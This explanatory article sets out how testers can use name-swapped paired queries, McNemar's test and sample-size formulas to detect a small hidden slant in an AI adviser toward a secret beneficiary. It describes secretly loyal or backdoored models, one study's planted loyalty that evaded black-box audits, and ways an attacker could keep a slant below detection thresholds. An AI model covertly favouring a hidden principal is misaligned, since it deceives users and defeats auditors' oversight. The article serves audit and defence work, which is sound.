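# Statistical detection of a small slant in AI advice toward a hidden beneficiary

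## What a hidden slant is and how paired queries reveal it

An AI system's advice has a hidden slant when its recommendations consistently favor one party slightly more than the merits of the case justify, and nobody has told the people taking the advice. This beneficiary may be a firm, a state, a political faction, or sometimes a single person. Security researchers study how somebody could plant such a slant in an AI model. Finding one is a statistical problem, similar to the one investigators of hiring discrimination have long faced in proving unequal treatment that no single rejection letter can show.

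Suppose a company asks an AI adviser which of two suppliers, Arden or Brevik, it should buy valves from. Their offers are equally good, so an even-handed adviser would choose each about 50 times in 100, but this one chooses Arden 51 or 52 times.

A single recommendation for Arden gives a reader no grounds to complain, because Arden's offer is as good as the other and the adviser can give sound reasons for it. It is also almost no evidence of a slant, since an adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100 is only 1.04 times as likely to name Arden on a given occasion as an even-handed one. Even a batch of 100 answers is weak evidence, because an even-handed adviser will pick Arden 52 or more times in about 38 per cent of such batches by luck.

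As the tester asks more questions, though, the effect of the slant grows faster than chance variation. The slant adds 2 picks for every 100 questions, while the typical chance deviation grows only with the square root of the number of questions. At 100 questions, the slant adds 2 picks and chance typically moves the count by 5. At 10,000 questions, the slant adds 200 picks and chance typically moves the count by 50, so an even-handed adviser would give Arden 5,200 picks or more in only about one in 30,000 tests of that size. The benefit to Arden also grows in proportion to the number of purchases, so over a million purchases it receives 20,000 more orders than an even split would bring.

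### Secret loyalties

A slant can arise without anyone intending it. A model whose training text is full of praise for a famous brand may lean toward that brand, which is ordinary favouritism. A deliberate slant is one form of secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It calls that actor the principal, and its examples include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have intentionally caused the model to behave this way. This requirement excludes slants that come only from a brand's fame, but it leaves some cases in doubt, such as Grok 4, a deployed model that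 looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions.

The paper sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty operates. With the narrowest activation, the loyalty needs a trigger the attacker defined, such as a password. With the broadest, the model assesses every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from one act the attacker specified to whatever the model judges useful in context.

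The purchasing adviser belongs at the broad end of the first dimension, since it leans toward Arden in any ordinary purchase and needs no password. It could fall almost anywhere on the second. Its distinguishing feature is that each act is small and deniable, and neither dimension measures size. Broad activation helps the tester, who can observe the adviser on thousands of everyday questions, but because each act is small, the tester needs many queries to detect the slant.

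Researchers disagree about which ways of subverting a model to worry about first. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank systematic political bias as the least concerning because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. That is plausible for a model that praises a ruling party whenever the subject comes up, but much less so for one that shifts only two picks in a hundred. In their fictional opening scenario, which is closer to the purchasing adviser, foreign operatives corrupt a coding agent so that it plants security holes at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. That agent acts only when it sees signs that the software is American, but an adviser can hide within normal variation in the same way. In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Joe Kwon (2026) puts subtly biased recommendations among the diffuse acts that may be harder to catch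 than a model's attempt to pass its secret loyalty on to a successor.

### The paired query

Counting how often the AI picks Arden cannot show whether it is slanted, because real offers are never exactly equal. If Arden delivers two days sooner, picking it 52 times in 100 may be fair. The paired query rules out that explanation by asking about the same two offers twice, with the suppliers' names swapped the second time.

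1. The tester writes a scenario, meaning one decision problem with two offers close in merit (say, one cheaper and one quicker), and fixes every word except the suppliers' names.
2. The tester makes two versions. In one, Arden's name stands on the cheaper offer and Brevik's on the quicker. In the other the names change places.
3. A coin toss decides which offer comes first on the page. Both versions keep that order.
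4. The adviser answers each version in a fresh conversation and must choose one supplier. The tester records the choice, or the refusal if there is one.
5. The tester sorts the pair. An adviser that takes the cheaper offer both times, or the quicker offer both times, has followed the offer. One that takes Arden both times, or Brevik both times, has followed the name, and the pair is discordant.

After many scenarios the tester counts the discordant pairs in Arden's favour and those in Brevik's. An even-handed adviser produces discordant pairs too, because language models choose their words partly at random, but it produces them equally in both directions. For an adviser that finds the two offers equally good and has no preference for either place on the page, 10,000 paired queries come out on average like this:

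| Adviser's two choices | Even-handed adviser | Adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arden both times (discordant) | 2,500 | 2,704 |
| Brevik both times (discordant) | 2,500 | 2,304 |
| Cheaper offer both times | 2,500 | 2,496 |
| Quicker offer both times | 2,500 | 2,496 |

The gap of 400 between the first two rows is the evidence. Many fairness audits report a "flip rate", which is how often the adviser switches offers when the names switch. But a single switch does not prove a slant, because an AI system's answer can change even when the prompt does not. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems invented patient cases and repeated identical prompts. Across six models, between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of the comparisons between two repeats showed different clinical decisions. On one case with signs of heart trouble, a model recommended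 intensive care the first time and not the second.

They also show mathematically that a real effect raises the flip rate by only the square of the shift in probability. With the slanted adviser, putting Arden's name on the cheaper offer in place of Brevik's raises the chance of that offer being chosen from 48 to 52 per cent, a shift of 0.04, whose square is 0.0016. Out of 10,000 pairs, the number of switches rises from the 4,992 that identical prompts would give to 5,008, a difference of 16 that no tester would notice. The direction of the switches can still reveal the slant. If the names make no difference, each discordant pair is as likely to favour Arden as Brevik, however often the adviser chooses the cheaper offer, so one answer per version is enough for a valid test across many scenarios, known as McNemar's test. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that opposite effects cancel in this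 test, so an adviser that favours Arden for valves and Brevik for pumps could show no overall slant.

### Why the order of the options matters

Company software often lists suppliers alphabetically, which would put Arden first every time. Language models have a marked tendency to pick the first option. In Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), *A Cue's Hidden Price*, GPT-4o chose between two matched products in 14,976 trials and picked the first one 56.3 per cent of the time, or about 65 per cent when the products differed little. At the lower rate, an adviser with no slant toward Arden would still pick it 56 times in 100 if it were always listed first, and this false slant would be three times as large as the real one.

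Models newer than GPT-4o are still sensitive to the order of options. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, and presented every pair in both orders. For two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, swapping the order reversed the choice in nearly half of the pairs with a definite answer. Yazan had switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the effect larger. A choice between equivalent suppliers is also close to the worst case, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the order effect mainly in choices where the two options have nearly the same value.

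Studies usually deal with the effect of option order by randomizing the order or balancing it exactly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shuffled eight products at random on a mock shop page, so that position would not favor any product across the 500 scenarios in each product category. Exact balance is easy with only two options. Buecheler and colleagues used all four combinations of which product carried the advertising claim and which stood first, each equally often, and the same scheme works with suppliers' names. The paired query already provides half of this balance, because the offers stay in the same order while the names are swapped, so each supplier stands first exactly once. An adviser that always picks the first option therefore picks the same offer both times and creates no discordant pair. The coin toss then keeps this habit from always helping the same offer.

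Balancing the order protects an even-handed adviser from a false accusation, but a habit of choosing by order can still conceal a preference. An adviser that always takes the first option gives Arden half the picks, which looks fair. One small model in the *Hidden Price* trials, Llama 3.1 8B, came close to this, choosing the first option in about 97 per cent of its answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports rates of choosing the first text from 10.9 to 92.3 per cent, depending on the model and the material. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions it had written with rival texts. It chose its own in 83 per cent of the items that it decided the same way in both orders, but order alone decided 72 per cent of the items, and over all trials it chose its own only 63 per cent of the time. A tester who finds Arden and Brevik level should therefore check how many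 pairs were decided by order before concluding anything about the names.

### The vocabulary of testing

Four terms from statistics recur in any plan for such a test. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect in question is zero: here, that the adviser's choices do not depend on which name stands on which offer. Effect size is how large the slant is. For the adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100 it is 2 percentage points, the distance from an even split. (Some authors would measure the gap between the two suppliers' shares, 52 against 48, and call the same slant 4 points.)

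The false alarm rate is the probability that the test gives a positive result when there is no slant. The tester sets it before seeing any data, commonly at 5 per cent. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this cut-off differs from the P value, which is calculated from the data. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true, not the probability that the adviser has no slant.

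Power is the probability that the test detects a slant of a stated size when the slant exists. If the tester runs 500 paired queries on the valve adviser, about 250 discordant pairs are expected. With exactly 250 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test reports a slant if at least 139 of them favour Arden. An adviser with a slant of 2 points reaches that number only about one time in three, so the power is roughly a third. A tester who took the lack of a detection to mean there was no slant would wrongly clear about two in three such advisers. Greenland and colleagues list as a common error the conclusion that an effect is absent because a result misses the cut-off.

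The opposite mistake becomes more likely as tests grow. According to the same paper, a slight breach of the test's assumptions can by itself produce a small P value in a very large study, and the P value does not identify which assumption failed. An auditor who asks 100,000 questions with Arden always at the top of the list will almost certainly wrongly find a slant in an even-handed adviser that has the usual sensitivity to list order. Since only large studies can detect a slant of one or two points, careful balancing matters more here than in most experiments.

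### What decides the cost

How hard a hidden slant is to detect depends partly on its size. Statistical power falls quickly as the slant shrinks, so finding a slant of 1 point takes about four times as many queries as finding one of 2 points.

Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates for the hidden beneficiary, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. The number rises to between 500 and 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to a laboratory's training systems. Banerjee calls either number tractably small. Joe Kwon agrees that defenders can draw up such a list but expects each candidate to require a lot of testing, because a tester has to probe the model in many contexts and separate systematic favouritism from noise. That caution seems right for slants of one or two points,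 and a longer list also makes a chance false alarm more likely.

Everything above assumes that somebody already suspects Arden. A tester without a suspect does not know which name to put into the scenarios, and knowing the name can matter a great deal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in small open models. Standard questioning techniques rarely exposed it, and only when the auditor already knew whose interests it served.

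## How many paired queries one named suspect requires

A tester who suspects Arden can write its name into every scenario but must decide how many scenarios to run. With too few, a slanted adviser will probably pass. For the simplest test, a single choice between equal offers, the number depends on the size of the slant, the false alarm rate and the power. With paired queries, it also depends on the share of discordant pairs, and a tester who chooses scenarios with that share in mind can cut the number of queries by more than half.

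### One choice between equals

The first test asks about each scenario only once, because repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one. A coin toss decides which offer carries Arden's name, so an even-handed adviser picks Arden half the time.

Write n for the number of answers and δ for the slant as a fraction, so that 2 points is 0.02. With an even-handed adviser, Arden's share of the picks averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Chance carries the share more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5, in one direction or the other, 5 per cent of the time, so a tester who accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate puts the cut-off there. With a slanted adviser, the share averages 0.5 + δ and has almost the same spread. It passes the cut-off 80 per cent of the time if its average lies 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. The slant therefore has to cover both distances:

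δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/δ², or about 1.96/δ²

(The second 1.96 is a coincidence.) For a slant of 2 points this comes to 4,900 answers. The standard deviation is then 0.71 points and the cut-off 51.4 per cent, and the slanted adviser's average of 52 per cent lies 0.84 standard deviations above that. The same formula gives the other rows, all for a 5 per cent two-sided false alarm rate and 80 per cent power:

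| Slant (points) | Arden's share of picks | Answers needed | Extra orders for Arden per million purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 196 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 55% | 785 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 52% | 4,900 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 51% | 19,600 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 78,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 50.1% | 1,960,000 | 1,000 |

The number of paired queries required grows with the inverse square of the slant. Detecting a slant half as large means halving the chance variation, which takes four times as many pairs. This favours whoever plants the slant, because halving it gives up half the benefit but quadruples the number of pairs the tester needs.

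Making the test stricter increases the number of answers needed much less than looking for a smaller slant does. Raising the power to 90 per cent adds about a third, and lowering the false alarm rate to 1 per cent adds about half. A tester who cares only about a lean toward Arden can run a one-sided test, which needs a fifth fewer answers, but must then ignore a lean toward Brevik, however large.

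A test that is too small can also overstate the slant it finds. With 100 answers the cut-off is about 60 picks, so any slant the tester reports will look like 10 points or more, even if the true figure is 2. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) documents the same problem in a comparison of methods for choosing which video frames an AI model sees. One method beat even spacing by 1.2 points on all 900 questions, but by 3.5 points on the first 200. When the researchers drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the 900, the wrong method came out ahead in 36 per cent of the sets, and only 2.8 per cent gave a significant result.

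### Counting only the discordant pairs

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. The derivation in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) takes their number as fixed and treats each one as a fair coin toss if the names make no difference. Call the pairs that went to Arden b and those that went to Brevik c. The tester computes

(b − c)/√(b + c)

and reports a slant if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This is the test from the previous section of the argument, a count of picks against an even split, with discordant pairs in place of answers. The table therefore still applies: if 55 per cent of discordant pairs favour Arden, the tester needs 785 discordant pairs.

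To turn that into a total, the tester needs two more figures. One is the discordant share ψ, the fraction of all pairs that are discordant. The other is the net difference D, which is the fraction of all pairs that go to Arden both times minus the fraction that go to Brevik both times. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, give the link between them: the proportion of discordant pairs favouring one side is 0.5 + D/(2ψ). Putting D/(2ψ) in place of δ in the forced-choice formula, and dividing by ψ to get from discordant pairs to all pairs, leaves

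n = 7.85 × ψ/D²

Suppose 20 per cent of pairs are discordant, with 11 per cent favouring Arden and 9 per cent favouring Brevik. The net difference is 2 percentage points, so the tester needs 7.85 × 0.2/0.0004, or about 3,900 pairs.

The net difference is twice the slant as the table measures it. In this example Arden gets 51 per cent of all the answers, a slant of 1 point. A single-choice test would need 19,600 answers to detect that slant, while the paired test needs 7,800, two for each pair. The paired test needs fewer because it drops scenarios in which the better offer wins both times, which add noise to the single-choice test. If the adviser in effect tosses a coin for every answer, half the pairs are discordant and pairing saves nothing. In that case, detecting the adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100 takes about 2,450 pairs, or 4,900 answers, the same number as in the single-choice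 test.

A tester with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the smallest net difference that n pairs will detect with 80 per cent power, which is 2.80 × √(ψ/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives this difference as 8.3 points for one of the video comparisons, in which 35 of 200 questions were discordant. That is well above the 1 to 5 points that papers in that field usually report.

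More exact formulas change the result little at this scale. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022), a guide to listening experiments in which people judge matched sounds, gives one that lowers the example's requirement from 3,924 pairs to 3,913. It also applies four methods of calculation to a one-sided test in which 12 per cent of pairs favour one side and 8 per cent the other, with answers ranging from 763 to 814 pairs.

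Statisticians disagree about which version of McNemar's test to use. Düvel and Kopiez prefer the exact binomial version, while *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that it has considerably less power than the approximate one. The choice matters for a clinical trial with 40 patients, but it makes little difference with 785 discordant pairs, where the exact test needs 421 in Arden's favour and the approximate test needs 420.

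Nobody knows the discordant share before the test starts, which is the harder problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on planning comparisons between language models, predicts the share by regression from earlier models' results. An AI adviser tested on new purchasing scenarios may have no such results, so the method of Schepers and colleagues is more useful. They designed it for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma. Partway through the trial, the researchers count the discordant pairs without looking at which operation did better, and recalculate the sample size from that count.

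The false alarm rate does not rise, because under the null hypothesis each discordant pair is still a fair coin toss, however many the trial collects. In 10,000 simulated trials per setting, power stayed between 83 and 86 per cent, against a target of 80. Looking too early raised the average total, from 79 pairs when the first look came after 60 pairs to 96 when it came after 15. A tester of AI advice can use the same method, provided the count shows only how many pairs are discordant and not which side they favour. Someone who watches Arden's lead and stops when it looks convincing will have a false alarm rate far above 5 per cent.

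### Why close calls make the best scenarios

Scenarios with fewer discordant pairs have a lower ψ, which reduces n = 7.85 × ψ/D² if the net difference, D, stays the same. But D usually shrinks too, because a supplier's name can change only a choice that was otherwise open. If Brevik's valves cost twice as much as Arden's and leak, an adviser with a small slant toward Brevik will still recommend Arden's.

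Suppose instead that the split among discordant pairs stays at 55 to 45 in Arden's favour. The tester then needs 785 discordant pairs, whatever share of all pairs is discordant. Collecting them takes about 3,900 pairs if 20 per cent are discordant and about 15,700 if only 5 per cent are. The calculations in Düvel and Kopiez follow the same pattern. For a fixed 60 to 40 split, the required total falls from 763 pairs when 20 per cent are discordant to 305 when half are, and both totals include about 153 discordant pairs.

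A fixed imbalance is a reasonable assumption because it follows from the logistic model, the standard statistical model of how choices are made. In that model, Arden's name multiplies the odds that the adviser will choose an offer by a constant, and Brevik's name divides them by the same constant. The merits of the offers therefore cancel out of the ratio between Arden's discordant pairs and Brevik's, but they still affect how many discordant pairs there are. If the adviser takes the better offer with probability p, the discordant share is roughly 2p(1 − p). That share is 50 per cent for a perfect tie, 20 per cent if the adviser takes the better offer 89 times in 100, and 5 per cent, a tenth of the share for a tie, if it does so 97 times in 100.

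A slant in percentage points therefore means little without a description of the scenarios. The adviser with the 55 to 45 imbalance has a slant of 2.5 points on perfect ties, 1 point where 20% of the pairs are discordant, and 0.25 points where 5% are.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found an extreme case of this in shopping advice. They offered three commercial models ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same rating, price and description, the models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimated that in head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time. When the invented brand was clearly better, the real brand won fewer than 5 per cent of the time. Across 14,395 trials in which quality varied widely, the brand explained 1.2 per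 cent of the variation in the models' rankings, and the product details explained 82.4 per cent. An auditor who looked only at those trials could have dismissed the preference for the real brand, even though it decided the outcome whenever the products were otherwise identical.

This case involves fame rather than a planted loyalty, and the preference is far stronger than 2 points. The invented brands won at most 6 per cent of ties but 64 to 80 per cent of comparisons in which they had the smallest advantage tested, a more abrupt change than the logistic model would suggest. If a planted slant works the same way, tests that use only roughly balanced scenarios may miss it.

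So it is worth balancing the offers before the real test. The tester can run a pilot with two invented supplier names and adjust the price of one offer until the adviser splits its choices about evenly, then freeze the text and put in the real names. Only the pilot should decide which scenarios stay, because keeping those in which Arden did well in the real test will make the adviser look slanted even if it isn't. If Arden is famous, the adviser may choose it whenever the offers are otherwise equal, and the tester then has to improve the rival offer until the adviser chooses each supplier some of the time.

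Auditors who cannot swap names have their own reason to look at close calls. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines only real decisions on scientific papers scored nearest the acceptance threshold, because those decisions could most easily have gone either way. It treats a positive result as evidence that one group faces a higher bar, but does not treat a negative result as evidence of equal treatment.

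Paired queries can require far fewer answers than single choices, especially when limited to close calls. If one purchase in ten is a close call, the adviser recommends Arden in 55 per cent of those, and the better offer always wins the rest, then the overall slant is half a percentage point. Detecting it would take 78,500 answers with single choices over the ordinary mix of purchases, about 7,850 with paired queries over the same mix, and about 785 with paired queries on close calls alone.

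An attacker could get around this by making the model favour Arden only on large contracts, or only when Arden's offer is clearly worse. Some of the queries should therefore use lopsided scenarios, even though each one is less useful for detecting an ordinary slant.

### Other scales for the same slant

Studies of AI bias report effects on several scales, so a tester has to convert them to a common scale to compare them. The example throughout is the adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100.

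The odds ratio for paired data is the number of discordant pairs on one side divided by the number on the other. For this adviser it is 2,704/2,304, or 1.17. Düvel and Kopiez cite a convention that a "small" effect starts at 1.22, so a slant that moves 20,000 orders in a million would fall below the threshold for a small effect.

Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions as h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. For 52 per cent against 50, it is 0.04. Equal values of h take about equal sample sizes to detect, unlike equal differences in percentage points. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) planted hidden instructions and sales language in one of 40 documents that AI models read before recommending earbuds. Apple's recommendation rate rose from 90 to 99 per cent with one model, and Samsung's rose from 28 to 40 per cent with another. Samsung's rise is larger in points, but Apple's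 has the larger h, 0.44 against 0.25, because a rate near 100 per cent varies less by chance.

Cliff's delta suits an adviser that scores the options instead of choosing between them. It is the probability that a randomly drawn score for Arden is higher than one for Brevik, minus the probability that it is lower. A 52 to 48 split corresponds to a delta of 0.04. If the scores follow a bell curve, Arden's average is 0.07 standard deviations higher than Brevik's, or 0.7 marks if the standard deviation is 10 marks.

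A purchasing manager may find a price easier to judge than any of these. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand had to be 7.3 per cent cheaper than the real one to win half the comparisons. A tester could likewise describe Arden's advantage as the discount Brevik would need to offer to be chosen as often as Arden.

### What answer probabilities save

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. The tester usually sees only the word. If the provider also reveals the probabilities, the tester can see directly that the model gave Arden 52 per cent and Brevik 48, instead of estimating those figures from thousands of draws.

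What remains is the variation between scenarios, since the name may matter more for valves than for pumps. Let s be the standard deviation, across scenarios, of the change in probability when the names switch. The number of paired queries becomes

n = 7.85 × s²/D²

For the adviser with a slant of 2 points, D is 4 points. If the change has a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios, the tester needs about 50 paired queries, compared with 2,450 when the tester can see only the chosen names.

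Reading the adviser's probabilities directly also makes lopsided scenarios useful again. In the logistic example, at the point where the adviser takes the better offer 97 times in 100, swapping the names moves that probability from about 97.1 to 97.6 per cent. Establishing that change from sampled answers would take 15,700 pairs. With the probabilities, the tester can see the change directly and convert it to odds to compare it with the change on a close call.

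Using probabilities doesn't reduce the number of queries when the model is certain of every answer. Swapping the names then either leaves the probability unchanged or flips it between about 0 and 1, so s² is roughly equal to ψ and the formula becomes the one for McNemar's test. A similar problem arises with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning may settle the answer and leave the final probability close to 0 or 1. A slant that worked through the reasoning would show up only over many separate runs. Probabilities therefore help most with short, direct answers, and they can be used only where the provider makes them available.

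### Three published calculations

Several sample-size calculations published in 2026 can be used to check these formulas. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared how often chatbots flatter users through their consumer apps and through the interface for programmers. They calculated that distinguishing a rate of 50 per cent from 57 per cent with 80 per cent power would take 796 observations in each condition, the same number that the standard formula for two groups gives.

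The forced-choice formula gives 400 answers for a slant of 7 points, compared with 1,592 observations when both rates must be estimated, as Klem and Peters had to do. Each estimated rate has its own chance error, but someone testing for a slant already knows that an even-handed adviser will give Arden exactly half. A tester who compares the suspect with a reference model loses this advantage.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether AI models that grade medical answers prefer their own answers. They estimated that detecting a win rate of 65 per cent against an expected 50, with 90 per cent power, requires about 114 observations. The forced-choice formula, with 1.28 in place of 0.84 for the higher power, gives 117, and a calculation using Cohen's h gives 114. The forced-choice figure is higher because the formula doesn't account for the slightly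 smaller chance variation at a rate of 65 per cent than at 50. For a slant of 2 points, the difference between the two methods is negligible.

The third figure comes from the earbud experiments, where Samsung's rate with Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 34 to 20 per cent, a drop that was not significant. Paeng calculated afterwards that detecting an effect of that size would take about 160 trials per condition, and the two-group formula gives 157. Paeng had run 50 per condition, which gives a power of just over a third, so the result is weak evidence on whether the manipulation affected Samsung.

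All three calculations concern effects of 7 to 15 points. Ansari and colleagues rightly describe their 620 medical questions as more than enough to detect a win rate of 65 per cent, but 620 independent choices are enough to reliably detect only a slant of 5.6 points or more. A tester looking for a slant of 1 or 2 points needs a larger sample than is normal in this literature.

### The smallest slant worth finding

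The number of queries required rises without limit as the slant shrinks, so the tester has to decide in advance how small a slant is worth finding. The best guide is the number of decisions the slant would change. An adviser with a slant of δ that handles N decisions changes about N × δ of them, fewer if some people ignore the advice. For a firm that makes 2,000 purchases a year, a slant of 2 points would change about 40 of them. The firm might reasonably decide that a slant of half a point, which would change about 10, is not worth 78,500 queries to detect. If ten million voters consult an adviser before an election, a slant of a tenth of a point could change up to 10,000 votes, and a test with two million answers may seem worthwhile.

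If at most m moved decisions out of N are tolerable, the forced-choice formula becomes n = 1.96 × (N/m)². A limit of 1,000 moved orders in 100,000 purchases corresponds to a slant of 1 percentage point, which takes 19,600 answers to detect. If the limit stays at 1,000 but the number of purchases rises to a million, the slant is a tenth of a point and the test requires 1.96 million answers, about twice as many as the adviser gives in its actual work.

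A small slant is therefore hard to find in ordinary business records. Even if names were assigned to offers at random, a slant that moves fewer than about 1.4 × √N of N decisions would have less than an 80 per cent chance of being detected in the full record. For a million purchases, that threshold is 1,400 orders. An attacker who moves only 1,000 has a nearly even chance of leaving no statistically significant trace, so a tester who wants better odds has to create close calls deliberately.

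The value of the decisions matters as well as their number. Ten defence contracts may matter more than 10,000 orders for valves. If the slant appears mainly on close calls, the tester also has to multiply it by the share of real decisions that are close to estimate its overall effect. If the slant is 5 percentage points on close calls and one purchase in ten is a close call, a million purchases would bring Arden 5,000 extra orders, not 50,000.

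The tester should fix the threshold before collecting data, and it matters just as much when the test finds nothing. In the video study, the researchers wanted to show that the methods were equivalent, but their 900 questions ruled out only a difference of 5 points, not one of 3. They based the 5-point threshold on the largest gains claimed in earlier papers and acknowledge that it is a choice.

To certify an adviser, an auditor usually declares its slant smaller than 2 points if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the slant lies entirely between −2 and +2. An adviser with no slant has an 80 per cent chance of passing if the auditor collects about 5,350 single answers, slightly more than the 4,900 needed to detect a slant of 2 points. If the adviser has a real slant of 1 point, which is also within the margin, the auditor needs about 15,500 single answers to give it the same chance of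 passing.

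## Why repeating a prompt adds less than writing a new one

The sample sizes above assume that every query uses a new scenario. Writing 490 scenarios and asking each one ten times would be much less work than writing 4,900, but the same number of answers would usually carry less information, because ten answers to one scenario share whatever is peculiar to it.

### Two sources of noise

An adviser's answers vary partly by chance. Asked about the same valves again, it may name the other supplier, and repeating the prompt averages out this variation. Answers also vary because scenarios differ. If the coin toss has put Arden's name on the better of two offers, Arden will win most of the repeats, however many there are. Averaging out the effect of the toss requires more scenarios, each with its own toss.

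Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic for tests of language models. With n scenarios and K repeats of each, the variance of the estimated slant is

(between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance / K) / n

Repeats reduce only the second term, the variance within a scenario, while new scenarios reduce both. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

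### What 10,000 answers are worth

Repeating a prompt adds less information when answers to the same scenario are more strongly correlated. This correlation, ρ, is the between-scenario variance divided by the sum of the between-scenario and within-scenario variances, and it is 1/3 in Miller's case. With K answers per scenario, dividing the total number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, gives the equivalent number of independent queries.

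Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios ten times each and the correlation between answers to the same scenario is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 10,000 answers provide about as much information as 2,700 independent queries. The table shows what further repeats of the same 1,000 scenarios would add in the single-choice test. The last column uses the false alarm rate and power from the previous section.

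| Repeats of each scenario | Answers | Worth in independent queries | Smallest detectable slant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,540 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,270 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,700 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 3,260 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 3,330 | 2.4 |

Reliably detecting a slant of 2 points takes 4,900 independent queries. These 1,000 scenarios can't provide that much information, however many times each is repeated. At least 1,470 scenarios would be needed.

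A tester who ignores the correlation between answers to the same prompt and treats all 10,000 answers as independent will calculate a standard error about half its true size. The false alarm rate will then be about 31 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

### Why paired queries can use more repeats

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for single choices, where one offer is often better than the other. Pairing largely removes that source of variation and leaves only differences in how much the supplier's name matters.

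In the earlier example of a 2-point slant, swapping the names changed the result by an average of 4 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios. This gives a between-scenario variance of 0.01. The within-scenario variance is about 0.49 on close calls, because each answer is nearly a coin toss. The correlation between repeats of a scenario is therefore only 0.02, and the design effect of ten repeats is 1.18. The tester could replace about 2,470 scenarios asked once with about 290 asked ten times, but would need 18 per cent more paired queries.

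*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of AI models. When two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling their answers typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the results and averaging over repeats cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models rather than supplier names and used only questions with right answers, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive for purchasing advice.

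Repeating prompts helps less if the slant is confined to a few kinds of purchase. Suppose the name determines the recommendation in 4 per cent of scenarios and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is still 4 points, but the tester needs about 190 scenarios even with unlimited repeats, compared with about 50 when the effect's standard deviation across scenarios is 10 points. A set of 50 would include only two affected scenarios on average.

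Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, makes its repeated answers vary less but does not necessarily reduce the total noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, with answer sampling the larger source at 0.8 and the choice of questions at 0.2. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behaviour under study. An adviser that chooses Arden 52 per cent of the time on a tie would choose it every time at temperature zero, so the test would not show how the adviser treats its customers.

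### How many repeats to buy

If a new scenario costs no more than a repeat, the tester should always write a new one. Usually somebody has to write and balance it, though. Let c be the cost of writing a scenario divided by the cost of one query. Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of repeats:

K = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

| Correlation between repeats | Writing costs as much as 1 query | As much as 10 queries | As much as 100 queries |
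|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 | 22 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The exact number of repeats matters little. In the middle cell, a tester using ten repeats instead of five spends 12 per cent more for the same precision.

The correlation matters more, and the tester has to estimate it in a pilot because it varies with what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared ten prompts across twelve models. Differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in the ideas' originality but 34 per cent in their number.

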